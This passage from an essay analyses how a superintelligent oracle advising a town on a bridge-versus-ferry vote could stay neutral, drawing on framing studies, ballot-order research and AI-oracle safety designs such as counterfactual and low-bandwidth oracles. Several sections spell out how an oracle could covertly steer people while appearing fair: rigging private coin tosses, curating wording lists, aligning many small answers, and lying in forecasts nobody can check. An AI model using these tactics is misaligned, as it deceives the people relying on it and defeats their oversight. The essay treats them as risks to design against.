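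In a companion study, *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*, Pouscoulous and Dulcinati had 425 people read short stories. In one, an employee about to take an exam asks a colleague whether he has to answer all the open questions, and she replies that he has to answer some of them. Readers were about equally likely to draw the implicature "not all" whether she stood to gain from helping him or from misleading him, but suspicion made them less likely to believe it if she gained from misleading him. An honest oracle that follows a literal rule has no such motive for residents to suspect.

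A superior advisor may even encourage people to read more into its words. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, gave people similar card descriptions, either with no stated author or supposedly from helpful players who had seen both cards. People drew more implicatures when they believed a helpful, knowledgeable person had written the description, and the town will probably see its oracle as helpful and knowledgeable too.

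The same experiments suggest that training might help. After two rounds in which "some" had to be compatible with "all", people drew fewer implicatures from "some" in the next round. The town's residents could practise on questions whose answers they already knew. But the effect didn't carry over reliably to a different kind of wording, and the researchers measured it only moments later. None of these studies tested an advisor that openly followed a literal rule for years, so residents might eventually do better than the participants did.

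### Which kinds of neutrality it can meet

Answering literally can be a neutral procedure when a question has only one literal answer, because the oracle must give that answer whichever option it favours. The oracle may still have a preference, though, and can act on it when a question has more than one literal reading. If someone asks whether the bridge is safe, the oracle can choose the reading of "safe" that supports its preference, unless the town has defined its terms in advance.

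Literal answering can't guarantee a neutral effect under any of the usual baselines. If the "No" about collapsed bridges decides the vote in favor of the bridge, the town has acted differently than it would have with no answer. It has probably also acted differently than it would have with full information, or after hearing from an engineer, who would surely have mentioned that the design was untested.

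The rule can even favour one side consistently. Suppose the residents ask about both options, "Has anyone ever been hurt on it?" The literal answer is very likely "Yes" for the ferry, which has made daily crossings for more than a century, and "No" for the bridge, which nobody has built.

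## Choosing the wording at random

When a question has several true answers, the oracle could let chance pick one. Under randomized framing, the oracle writes several versions of the same answer, varying the wording or order, and a coin flip or die roll determines which one the town reads. The oracle can still use everything it knows about the residents, including how they react, to write clearly, as long as it doesn't choose the version they see.

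The political theorist Martin Wilkinson gave the best defence of this idea in 2013. Ivanković and Moles quote him as saying that under a random layout, nobody is "under anyone else's control". In a short article on the ethics of nudging, Wilkinson argues that manipulation requires someone who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. On his account, manipulation is wrong because of how it influences people, not because of what it leads them to do. If a coin toss selects the wording "a 10% chance of failing" and some residents are frightened, the wording has influenced them, but nobody has used their fear to get a result.

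### What a fair coin changes

Suppose 80% of residents would vote for the bridge after reading wording A, and 50% after reading wording B. If a fair coin picks the wording, the average level of support is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

If wording A puts nobody off, 50 people in a hundred vote for the bridge either way, 20 vote for the ferry either way, and the coin decides the other 30 votes. If wording A puts some people off while attracting others, the coin decides more votes, up to 70 in a hundred.

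Without the coin, an oracle that wanted the bridge would send A, and 80% would choose the bridge. An oracle that wanted the ferry would send B, and 50% would choose the bridge. With the coin, the average is 65% whichever option the oracle wants. Randomizing therefore stops the oracle's wishes from affecting the result, but the 30 people are still as easily influenced by the wording.

Choosing the wording at random is more useful when many people decide separately. If a thousand patients a year at a hospital chose between surgery and radiation, and reacted like McNeil's participants, 82% or 56% would choose surgery, depending on the wording. Tossing a coin to choose each patient's wording would give about 69% every year, and no surgeon could change the total through wording. The individual patient gains less, since the toss still decides the treatment of 26 people in a hundred.

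The town hears one answer and votes once. If building requires more than half the vote, the town builds the bridge after hearing wording A and keeps the ferry after hearing wording B, which produces a tie. Support in the town is never 65%, which is an average over many imaginary towns, half of which build the bridge. Luck may even out if the town asks the oracle fifty questions, but a lucky toss about the school roof doesn't make up for a bad decision about the bridge.

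### Names on ballots

Election officials have dealt with a similar problem for more than a century, because voters tend to favour names near the top of a ballot. Miller (2010), in *Election by Lottery*, recommends that officials draw a random order, then rotate it from district to district so that each candidate comes first in about the same number of places. Voters are still as susceptible to the order as before, but rotation spreads the advantage evenly among the candidates.

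New Hampshire used both steps until 2008, when it dropped the rotation for its presidential primaries. Officials drew the letter Z as the starting point and used the same order everywhere, which put Hillary Clinton fourth of 21 Democrats and Barack Obama eighteenth. Miller writes that, based on past elections, this order may have given Clinton as much as three percentage points, her margin of victory.

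The best measurements come from California, where officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates, then rotate that order through 80 districts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) analyses 473 candidates in statewide races from 1978 to 2002. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points.

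| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.1 (n.s.) | 1.9 |
| Republicans | −0.1 (n.s.) | 2.2 |
| Minor parties | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Ballot order seems to matter most when voters have little other information. Voters in a general election can learn a good deal from the party label, but in a primary all the candidates share it. A different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of primary races. The general election estimates for the major parties are uncertain enough that a gain of nearly a percentage point could have gone undetected.

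California also publicizes its draw, so voters could have known that being listed first meant nothing, but the effect appeared anyway. Residents might likewise react to the wording even if they knew it was chosen by a coin flip.

Rotation has its own weakness, because one draw fixes the order in every district. An earlier study had found that George W. Bush did about nine points better in 2000 where California's ballots listed him first than where they listed him last. Ho and Imai showed that the districts that listed him first also had more registered Republicans. When they compared first place with all the other positions, the gain fell to about one point, which could easily have been chance. A town that alternated wordings street by street could send one wording mostly to streets where residents already wanted the bridge. A separate toss for each voter would make this much less likely.

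California's local elections are closer to the town's situation because, as Miller notes, the state doesn't rotate names in them, so each race depends on a single draw. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) found that the first-listed candidates for city councils and school boards won four to five percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used data on more than 29,000 local elections and estimated that being listed first added only 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote, but 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning.

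First place also helped some candidates more than others. Among those who didn't already hold the office, it added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. A fair draw can therefore favour one side on average. Suppose that putting the bridge first adds six points to its support, while putting the ferry first takes away only two, because everybody already knows the ferry. A fair toss between the two orders then gives the bridge an average gain of

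(6 − 2) / 2 = 2 points.

### Warnings and harmful wordings

Some presentations are hard to randomize. Ivanković and Moles discuss a case from Cohen, a writer on informed consent, in which a doctor knows how framing works and a patient has asked for help. They can hardly imagine this doctor choosing the frame at random, and they find it just as unclear what a random park or cafeteria would be.

The objection is weaker for written answers. A doctor could toss a coin between "90 in a hundred survive" and "10 in a hundred die", but can't randomize the rest of the consultation, including the tone of voice and the replies to questions nobody foresaw. The oracle would face a milder version of this problem when residents asked follow-up questions, because every reply would need its own list of wordings and its own random draw.

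Grill accepts that randomizing would avoid intentional nudging but thinks it "seems silly". He sees nothing wrong with choosing whichever of two warning signs at a power station is more likely to make people careful. He is surely right about warnings. If the riverbed is too soft, and residents would notice "the piers will sink" but overlook a sentence about bearing capacity, tossing a coin between the two would give the town an even chance of missing the danger. Everyone who reads a warning wants it to work, so the oracle can choose the wording that works best. Randomizing makes more sense when the readers want different things, as the bridge's supporters and opponents do.

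A harder objection, from Ivanković and Moles, is that if the draw is completely random, nobody can veto a harmful result, such as the cafeteria layout that promotes iron-supplemented food. If somebody removes the harmful layouts first, a designer is again influencing the choice. Ivanković and Moles ask why designers who have already "dirtied" their hands in this way shouldn't also remove the layouts that do no good.

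A screener could use tests that don't depend on which option a wording favours, removing only wordings that are false or that most readers misunderstand. But "misunderstand" can be interpreted loosely, and an oracle that screened its own list would know which removals helped its side. Suppose five wordings lead to the bridge and five to the ferry. If the oracle removes two of the ferry wordings as unclear, and the draw from the remaining eight is fair, the chance of a bridge rises from 50% to 5/8, or about 63%. If it removes four, the chance rises to 5/6, or about 83%, even though the draw is still fair.

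### Who holds the dice

The oracle could also cheat on the draw. If it may toss a coin in private up to five times and stop as soon as it likes the result, it gets its preferred wording with probability

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%.

Each toss would be fair, and the oracle could truthfully say that a coin had picked the wording. A resident who saw only the final answer would have no way to tell.

A county clerk in New Jersey showed how hard it is to prove that someone has rigged a draw. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985) concerned Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat whose office in Essex County drew lots to decide which party came first on the ballot. The Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws. The chance of doing at least that well with a fair draw is

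42 / 2⁴¹, or about one in 52 billion.

The court wrote that few reasonable people would attribute this to blind chance. But nobody had proved fraud, the election was over, and the court let the draw stand. In *Ballot Draw Day*, Wildstein (2026), one of the Republicans who sued, recalls watching the disputed draw through a glass partition. Wildstein suspected that Caputo had frozen one of the capsules or marked it with a fingernail, but still doesn't know how Caputo did it.

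The judges recommended that the clerk assemble the capsules in plain view, face the witnesses without a barrier, and show them both the losing and winning slips. They also suggested a nonpartisan monitor. Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone* reports that the election researcher Julia Sass Rubin recommends nonpartisan clerks and says a computer can easily randomize the order for each voting district. Physical dice may be safer for the town because residents can watch them roll. A superintelligence might be able to predict or influence a computer, and residents couldn't easily check it.

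The list also has to be final before the draw. California draws its alphabet only after nearly all the candidates have committed to running, so they can't respond to the result. Ireland's ballots were alphabetical, and Miller reports that in the 1980s one politician, Sean Loftus, changed his name to Sean Alderman Dublin Day-Rockall Loftus. An oracle that knew the die would land on four could similarly list its favourite wording fourth. The town should therefore have the oracle publish a numbered list before a resident rolls the die at the meeting.

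### Who writes the list

Even a fair draw is limited to the wordings on the list. If the oracle offers one wording that would lead 80% of voters to support the bridge and another that would lead 60% to support it, the town builds the bridge whichever wording is drawn. A superior advisor can predict the response to each wording, so it could steer the town by choosing which wordings to list, without tampering with the draw.

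Tossing a coin separately for each voter wouldn't solve this. In a town of a thousand voters, wordings A and B would produce about 65% support, and the bridge would almost certainly be approved. Suppose the oracle replaces B with wording C, which would lead only 10% of voters to support the bridge.

| Wordings on the list | Support for the bridge under each | One toss for the whole town | A separate toss for each voter |
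|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% and 50% | Bridge half the time | About 65% support, so almost certainly the bridge |
| A and C | 80% and 10% | Bridge half the time | About 45% support, so almost certainly the ferry |

Separate tosses take the decision away from chance and give it to whoever wrote the list. (The figures assume that neighbours don't compare their letters. If they do, many of them will see both wordings.)

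There is also no natural list of wordings to choose from. "A 90% chance of lasting", "nine chances in ten of lasting" and "90 chances in a hundred of lasting" all use the same frame. If an oracle picked at random from those three and a single sentence about the chance of failing, it would have three chances in four of using the favourable frame. The list also has to cover choices that people don't usually think of as wording. Wilkinson contrasts "X doubles your risk of a stroke" with a sentence saying that the risk rises from 0.001% to 0.002%. An oracle could choose at random how to phrase the doubling and still never mention how small the risk was.

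New Jersey's primaries are an example of a draw that mattered less than what officials had arranged beforehand. Most counties put the candidates endorsed by party leaders in a single column, called the county line. According to the *Verified Complaint* (2024) in a federal lawsuit, this layout "nudges voters to select them", while opponents could end up alone in distant columns. Rutgers' *New Jersey holds first primaries since the exile of ‘ballot Siberia’* (2024) gives Rubin's estimate that candidates on the line got an average boost of 38 points between 2002 and 2022. Some of that boost may come from the endorsement and not the layout, but it is far larger than the roughly two points that Ho and Imai found for being listed first in a major-party primary.

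Knapp (2026), in *New Jersey’s old ballot system reaches the end of the line*, reports that a judge approved the last county's settlement in August 2026, formally ending the system across the state. The reformers kept the draw, but under the settlement, as The Jersey Vindicator describes it, the county can no longer use the draw for one race to place a whole group of endorsed candidates.

The town could do the same by having the bridge's supporters and the ferry's supporters write one wording each, with the oracle checking only that both are true and mean the same thing. The oracle would then have much less control over the list, though each side would write the most slanted wording that would pass the check.

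### Wordings, facts or whole answers

Randomizing does the least harm when the versions differ only in wording or order. All 48 versions give residents the same three facts, so the draw doesn't deprive any resident of information they need.

A random draw among facts can leave out the one that matters. If the oracle picks three of its ten facts at random, each has a 30% chance of being included, so the town misses the rise in rents seven times in ten. If it picks three from ten thousand, the town will almost certainly hear three trivial ones. The draw would hide the oracle's preferences, but it would also waste the judgment the town consulted it for. The oracle could partly fix this by grouping facts that are about equally important and randomizing only within each group, but it could then steer the town through how it grouped them.

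Choosing at random between whole answers leaves even more to chance. If a coin decides between the cost answer and the commuter answer, the town learns about either money or its future neighbours, and votes accordingly. Wilkinson could still say that nobody controlled the residents, but they would have voted without half the information they needed, even though the oracle could have given them all of it.

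### Tossing a coin or showing both versions

For a single vote on the bridge, giving residents both wordings is usually better than choosing one at random. Both methods stop the oracle from picking the frame it prefers, but when residents get both wordings, a coin toss doesn't determine which one they see. A coin toss is still useful for deciding which wording comes first.

A random draw is the better choice when there is room for only one version, as in the title of a ballot measure. It also helps when a fact, such as the cost of the bridge, can be framed in too many ways to fit in one answer, since a draw could pick two of them. The case for a draw is even stronger when thousands of people decide separately and the main worry is that someone might bias the combined result.

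Randomizing can also show the town how much the wording matters. Before the real vote, the town could send wording A to 500 randomly chosen residents and wording B to the other 500, and ask both groups how they would vote. The measured difference between the groups would be accurate to within about six percentage points, which is enough to detect the 30-point gap between A and B but not a two-point effect like those on California's ballots. The town could then publish the result and give everyone both wordings before the vote.

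## Predictions that change what they predict

Choosing at random between two wordings does little harm if both mean the same thing. But for some questions, the oracle could give either of two contradictory answers, and whichever one it gives will come true.

Suppose the town has handed its ferry to a private company, and residents ask the oracle whether the company will close within a year. If the oracle answers "Yes", investors will withdraw their money and the company will close. If it answers "No", they will keep it invested and the company will survive. Either answer would come true, so aiming to tell the truth doesn't help the oracle choose. Tossing a coin would only leave the company's survival to chance.

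Even investors who aren't gullible do best by selling first if they read "Yes" and expect the others to sell. This is true even if all of them would prefer the company to survive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a model whose forecast of a falling stock market causes a sell-off that makes the market fall. The paper warns that people may bring about a predicted bad outcome if doing so is rational for each of them.

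An oracle may favour one outcome even if its designers reward it only for accuracy. Suppose a ferry company that loses its investors closes 99% of the time, while one that keeps them survives the year only 90% of the time, since the engine may still fail. Predicting closure ("Yes") would be right more often than predicting survival ("No"), so the oracle would answer "Yes", which would drive the investors away and probably close the ferry.

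### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but occasionally a random event, which they call an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens, compares the outcome with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do get to read the answer, the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

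*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value of whatever it was predicting, and *S*(*F*, *o*) is a score for accuracy. *I*<sub>E</sub> equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle does best on average by reporting the value it really expects. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* has an average of *m* and a variance of *v*, the expected score is

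−*v* − (*m* − *o*)²,

which is highest when *o* = *m*. An answer that nobody reads can't change *F*, so the oracle's best policy is to report the average value of *F* in a world where its answer stays hidden.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works. The oracle has no incentive to influence what happens after people read an answer, because that doesn't affect its reward.

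Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of whatever the network predicted. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and once people have read this, the company earns

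0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read. A prediction *p* that is still right after people read it has to satisfy

*p* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*p*,

so 0.4*p* = 4.2 and *p* = 10.5. An oracle could also try to leave the company's profit exactly as it would have been. It would then need 4.2 + 0.6*p* = 6, so it would have to predict 3.

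| Prediction people read | Profit that follows | What is special about this prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | It leaves the profit unchanged |
| 6 | 7.8 | It is right about the world where nobody reads it |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | It is right about the world where people do read it |

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer, but its prediction is wrong once people read it. The accurate oracle helps create the profit it reports. Compared with giving no answer, the accurate oracle adds 4.5 to the company's profit and the counterfactual oracle adds 1.8. The only prediction that adds nothing is wrong whether or not people read it. An oracle trained to have a neutral aim can therefore still give answers that change the outcome, even when the baseline is no answer.

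This could hurt the ferry company more than the imaginary one. Suppose the ferry company has a 30% chance of closing if nobody reads a prediction, and its investors will leave if they read any figure above 20%. The counterfactual oracle reports 30%, so the investors leave and the company closes. The oracle had nothing to gain from the closure, and its figure was right for the case where nobody reads it. It could tell the investors that the figure assumes this, but they would then have to work out how their own reaction changes the figure, which is part of what they wanted to know.

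For warnings, though, the town needs a forecast of what would happen without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the oracle predicts that the ferry's hull will fail in March, the town will repair the hull and be glad that the prediction was wrong. An oracle rewarded for being accurate after people had read its answers would have a reason to report only the disasters that nobody could prevent.

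The design also limits what the town can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, and it must do so when the answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. To get good forecasts about bridges, the town would sometimes have to build a bridge without reading the forecast. The town also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

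### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of permitted answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or the names of several companies. People always read the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. Because the list is short, the oracle can't search through thousands of selections and wordings, and the town can examine every possible answer before it asks.

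But a short list doesn't help with the ferry company, because a single word from the oracle can determine whether it closes. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst ones to ask. If an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, they write, it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. "Is the riverbed soft?" meets that standard, unlike "Will the ferry company close?" Other questions are harder to classify because the result depends on how people would react to each answer, which the oracle can predict much better than the town can.

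Short answers can also add up. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³ = 8,192 different sequences, more than the 5,760 answers an oracle could build by selecting, wording and ordering three facts out of ten. The facts will settle most yes-or-no questions, so the oracle has a real choice only where either answer would come true. But a few such questions may be enough. Suppose the residents ask about sixteen harbour businesses that are as fragile as the ferry company, and each answer moves support for the bridge by half a percentage point in one direction or the other. If the oracle pays no attention to the bridge, most of these shifts cancel out, and the typical total is about

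0.5 × √16 = 2 points.

An oracle that wanted the bridge could make all sixteen point the same way and gain 8 points without any single answer looking suspicious.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding each answer separately, so that the oracle gains nothing from the later effects of a series of answers. If the answers could do harm in combination, they also advise settling the reward for one before asking the next question. These measures remove the oracle's incentive to plan ahead, but an accidental shift of 2 points can still decide a close vote. Settling each reward first would also be slow, since the town would have to wait up to a year to learn whether the ferry company had closed.

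### Accurate forecasts that nobody wants

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for forecasts that influence what they forecast, but the problem is much older. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself, because people would act on it. In 1954 Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect, as the forecast of 10.5 does for the imaginary company. Such a forecast exists as long as the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly.

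A forecaster can find a forecast that stays accurate after it is published without understanding why people react to it. If the forecaster predicts a profit of 6, the actual profit is 7.8. If it then predicts 7.8 for an identical company, the profit is 8.88, and if it keeps using the latest result as its next forecast, its forecasts approach 10.5. Researchers call a forecasting model performatively stable when retraining it on the outcomes it has caused would no longer change it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning methods reach stability if they do nearly as well as the best single model would have done in hindsight. The result covers cases where nobody had previously found a way to reach stability.

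Stability alone does not make a forecast good, however. "The ferry company will close" is a stable forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity, but warns that they are "not always desirable". A good record is therefore weak evidence that an oracle foresees events without causing them. If the oracle predicts that six fragile businesses will close, and all six do, the town may trust it more the next time, even if its predictions helped cause the closures.

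An experiment shows how a forecaster can appear to improve without learning anything. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered 201 people two boxes in each of five rounds. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. In reality, the system predicted one box in every round for half the participants and both boxes in every round for the other half. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the rounds.

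The improvement came from the people whom the system expected to take both boxes. Those who took only Box B got nothing, which gave them an ordinary reason to change their choice, so special faith in AI isn't needed to explain the result. But an observer who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was learning more about its users.

Another of their experiments raises a difficulty for the counterfactual oracle. Participants chose once, without seeing the prediction first. When they believed an AI had predicted their choice, 41% gave up the guaranteed dollar in Box A, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what Box B held. A prediction about people's choices can apparently influence them even while it is hidden. After an erasure, the residents would still know that the oracle had predicted their vote, so it would be forecasting a town that knows a hidden answer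 exists, which may vote differently from a town that never asked.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. To avoid swaying an election by forecasting it, for example, the system could predict as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. Its answers would then resemble a counterfactual oracle's and be equally wrong about a world where people read them. A second copy of the system could check each prediction and withhold any whose influence would violate ethical guidelines.

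Withholding the answer wouldn't protect the ferry company if investors took the silence as bad news. They would have reason to do so if the system readily answered "No" about healthy companies.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the proposal, handles self-fulfilling answers differently. Its predictor learns from a fixed set of data. The effects of its answers don't feed back into the same round of training, so training can't favour a predictor for the outcomes it brings about. This is a more direct way to give the predictor a neutral aim than the counterfactual oracle, which requires people to hide answers.

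A separate program then decides what to release. It looks for a probability that the predictor would still give after allowing for the effect of releasing it, just as 10.5 allows for its own effect. The ferry company has two such probabilities of closing, one near zero and one near 100%. The program has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, and these may favour the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. If they do, and closure counts as harm, the program will report the probability near zero, and the company will almost certainly survive.

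Most residents would probably welcome that answer, and they could find out who wrote the rule and why. But the rule isn't neutral, because it depends on which outcome an answer favours. A resident who wants the bridge might not agree that losing the ferry is a harm.

The paper also proves, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. The proof covers only harms that would require many coordinated errors, not harm from an honest forecast, such as one that leads a ferry company to close. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, so whoever deploys the system has to check for this separately.

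In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. A predictor announces the chance that the next step will be to the right, and any figure it announces from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance. It could therefore steer the marker while being perfectly accurate. The remedy is to make the predictor treat mirror-image futures alike, so that if it announces 70% when the marker is three steps left of centre, it must announce 30% when the marker is three steps right of centre. It then can't steer the marker towards a chosen spot on one side, though it can still steer it back to the centre. The bridge and the ferry aren't mirror images, so this kind of symmetry would probably limit steering less in the town's case.

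### Leaving the oracle nothing to choose

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer, because whoever reads the answer is no longer in the situation it describes. Heitzig also thinks that an oracle takes an action when it picks one of several self-fulfilling answers, and proposes that it instead report a set of values fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. This is meant to remove the oracle's choice while accepting that its answer will influence people.

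In simple cases, the set is a range from the value with no information to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking again and again. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company, the range would be 6 to 10.5. Heitzig proves that the rule always gives an answer. The proof that the answer takes this simple form assumes, among other things, that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that the single values in it would provoke.

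Someone still has to choose the rule. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure come true, though 80% would be precarious. Without any information, the chance is 40%. The smallest set that meets Heitzig's conditions lies between 10% and 40%, because someone who starts at 40% and keeps asking drifts down to 10%. Another version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling figure, so its range is 10% to 90%. The narrower range might discourage her investors, while the wider one gives them very little information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. A town that fixed one version for all its questions would at least stop the oracle from switching between them to suit itself.

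The town could also avoid the problem by changing the question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, officials impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, they do nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions hold whatever the officials do. This works whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision it is conditioned on.

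The residents could likewise ask what will happen to the ferry company if most investors stay, and if most leave. The oracle would answer that the company will probably survive if they stay and close if they leave. The oracle then no longer has to choose between two contradictory answers, and the investors have to decide for themselves whether to stay. They may still panic, but they might instead agree to leave their money in for a year.

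However, only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other forecast. An oracle that wanted the bridge could falsely claim that the company would fail even if the investors stayed. The investors would then leave, the company would close, and nobody would discover the lie. Conditional questions are therefore safest with an oracle whose training has already removed any incentive to steer.

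## Rules set by the asker and second opinions

A town that decides in advance how its oracle must report self-fulfilling forecasts could also set rules for the rest of the answer. It might require an equal number of points for each side, a fixed format for risks and a source for every claim. It might also have a few residents write the summary from the oracle's findings. If someone complained that the answer had tilted the vote, the oracle could reply that it had only followed the town's rules.

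The strength of that reply depends on how many answers the rules permit. An oracle with only one permitted answer can't steer. The rules may still change the result of the vote, but the town chose them. Most rules permit more than one answer. If the town asks for two of the five facts for the bridge and two of the five against it, the oracle has 10 × 10 = 100 selections to choose from, compared with 210 if it could pick any four of the ten. Each of the 100 includes facts from both sides, but an oracle that wanted the bridge could still pair the two strongest points for it with the two weakest objections.

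| Rule | What it prevents | What the oracle can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Two points for each side | Answers that give only one side | Which two points |
| Every risk as a number in 100 over thirty years | Picking a period that makes a risk look large or small | Which risks to mention |
| A source for every claim | Claims that nobody can trace | Which well-sourced facts to leave out |
| A summary written by residents | Wording and order that suit the oracle | What material the residents receive |

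Requiring an equal number of points for and against a proposal can also mislead. If the oracle knew of nine serious objections to a bridge and one small advantage, a rule that it give one point on each side would make a bad idea look evenly balanced.

The town can agree to a rule without agreeing to its effects. Suppose the residents agree to list the options alphabetically, which puts "bridge" before "ferry", and only the oracle knows that this will add two points to the bridge's support. The residents have not agreed to those two points. If the oracle tells them, each side will judge the rule by whom it helps, and the vote on the rule will become an early vote on the bridge. Residents who knowingly accepted the risk of a small bias either way have little to complain about, though they have more if the oracle suggested the rule.

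### Patient decision aids

Medicine already uses rules of this kind. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or online tool that sets out a medical decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration has developed standards for these aids since 2003. Under its standards for balance, given in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021), information should be objective, complete and unbiased, and presented "in a way that does not favor one option over another".

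The checklist items in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* are more concrete. An aid should let patients compare the good and bad features of the options and, where appropriate, tell them what will happen if they do nothing. Where feasible, it should give the probabilities for every option over the same period and out of the same number of people. It should also show the probabilities in more than one way, such as words, numbers and diagrams. Under these rules, the town's oracle would have to give the costs of the bridge and the ferry over the same thirty years and explain that keeping the ferry means buying a new engine.

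Developers who use the checklist still have to choose which features and evidence to include, how much detail to give, and which option to list an argument under, as Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) point out in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*. The daily meetings on deck could be listed as a benefit of the ferry, a harm of the bridge, or both, in which case some readers might count them twice.

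Researchers also disagree about whether an aid may favor one option to correct a bias patients already have, for example by putting a neglected option first. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that developers could correct misconceptions in a separate section and keep the main information balanced. That would suit the town better, because an oracle allowed to counter the residents' biases would also decide which of their opinions were biases.

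Developers of patient decision aids often fall short of the standards. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids* found that no aid for early breast cancer met all the criteria, with scores ranging from 31% to 92%. *Patient decision aids* (Gheondea-Eladi, 2019) examined twenty aids from an IPDAS list and found that twelve left some branches of the decision undiscussed. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* found that fewer than a quarter of the aids disclosed whether their authors stood to gain from what patients chose. A superior advisor could follow every item on the town's checklist perfectly, so the town should worry more about what the checklist leaves out.

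### Measuring balance and its results

Researchers usually measure balance by asking the people who used the aid. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies with at least ten respondents each, and all ten relied on users' ratings. The share of users who called the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. For the six aids that displayed the options side by side, the share was at least 70%. For the other four, two of which may also have used such a display, it was between 16% and 57%. But these were different aids for different decisions, so the display may not explain the gap.

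User ratings also can't reveal the omission that matters most to the town, because a resident who has never connected bridges with rents won't notice that an answer leaves rents out and may rate it as balanced. Martin and colleagues recommend that aids be tested for bias by experiment in addition, and that both patients and experts from several perspectives be asked. The town could similarly show a draft answer to the ferry's captain and the engineer.

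The evidence that decision aids help people is fairly strong. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the health research organisation Cochrane, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than those who received usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values, though only 21 trials measured this. The two groups regretted their decisions about equally. According to *Clarifying Values*, exercises that explicitly ask patients about their priorities reduced choices that conflicted with those priorities by four percentage points.

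Decision aids can also change what people choose. In an earlier version of the Cochrane review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that aids reduced the number of people choosing a blood test for prostate cancer by 12%, but raised the number starting new diabetes medicines by 65%. The number choosing major elective surgery fell by 14%, a borderline significant result, and *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* found no such effect. For most other tests, the aids made no difference. The aids don't seem to push people consistently towards or away from treatment. Whether they steered anyone away from the prostate test depends on what the patients' choices are compared with, since those who declined it may have chosen as any well-informed person with their values would.

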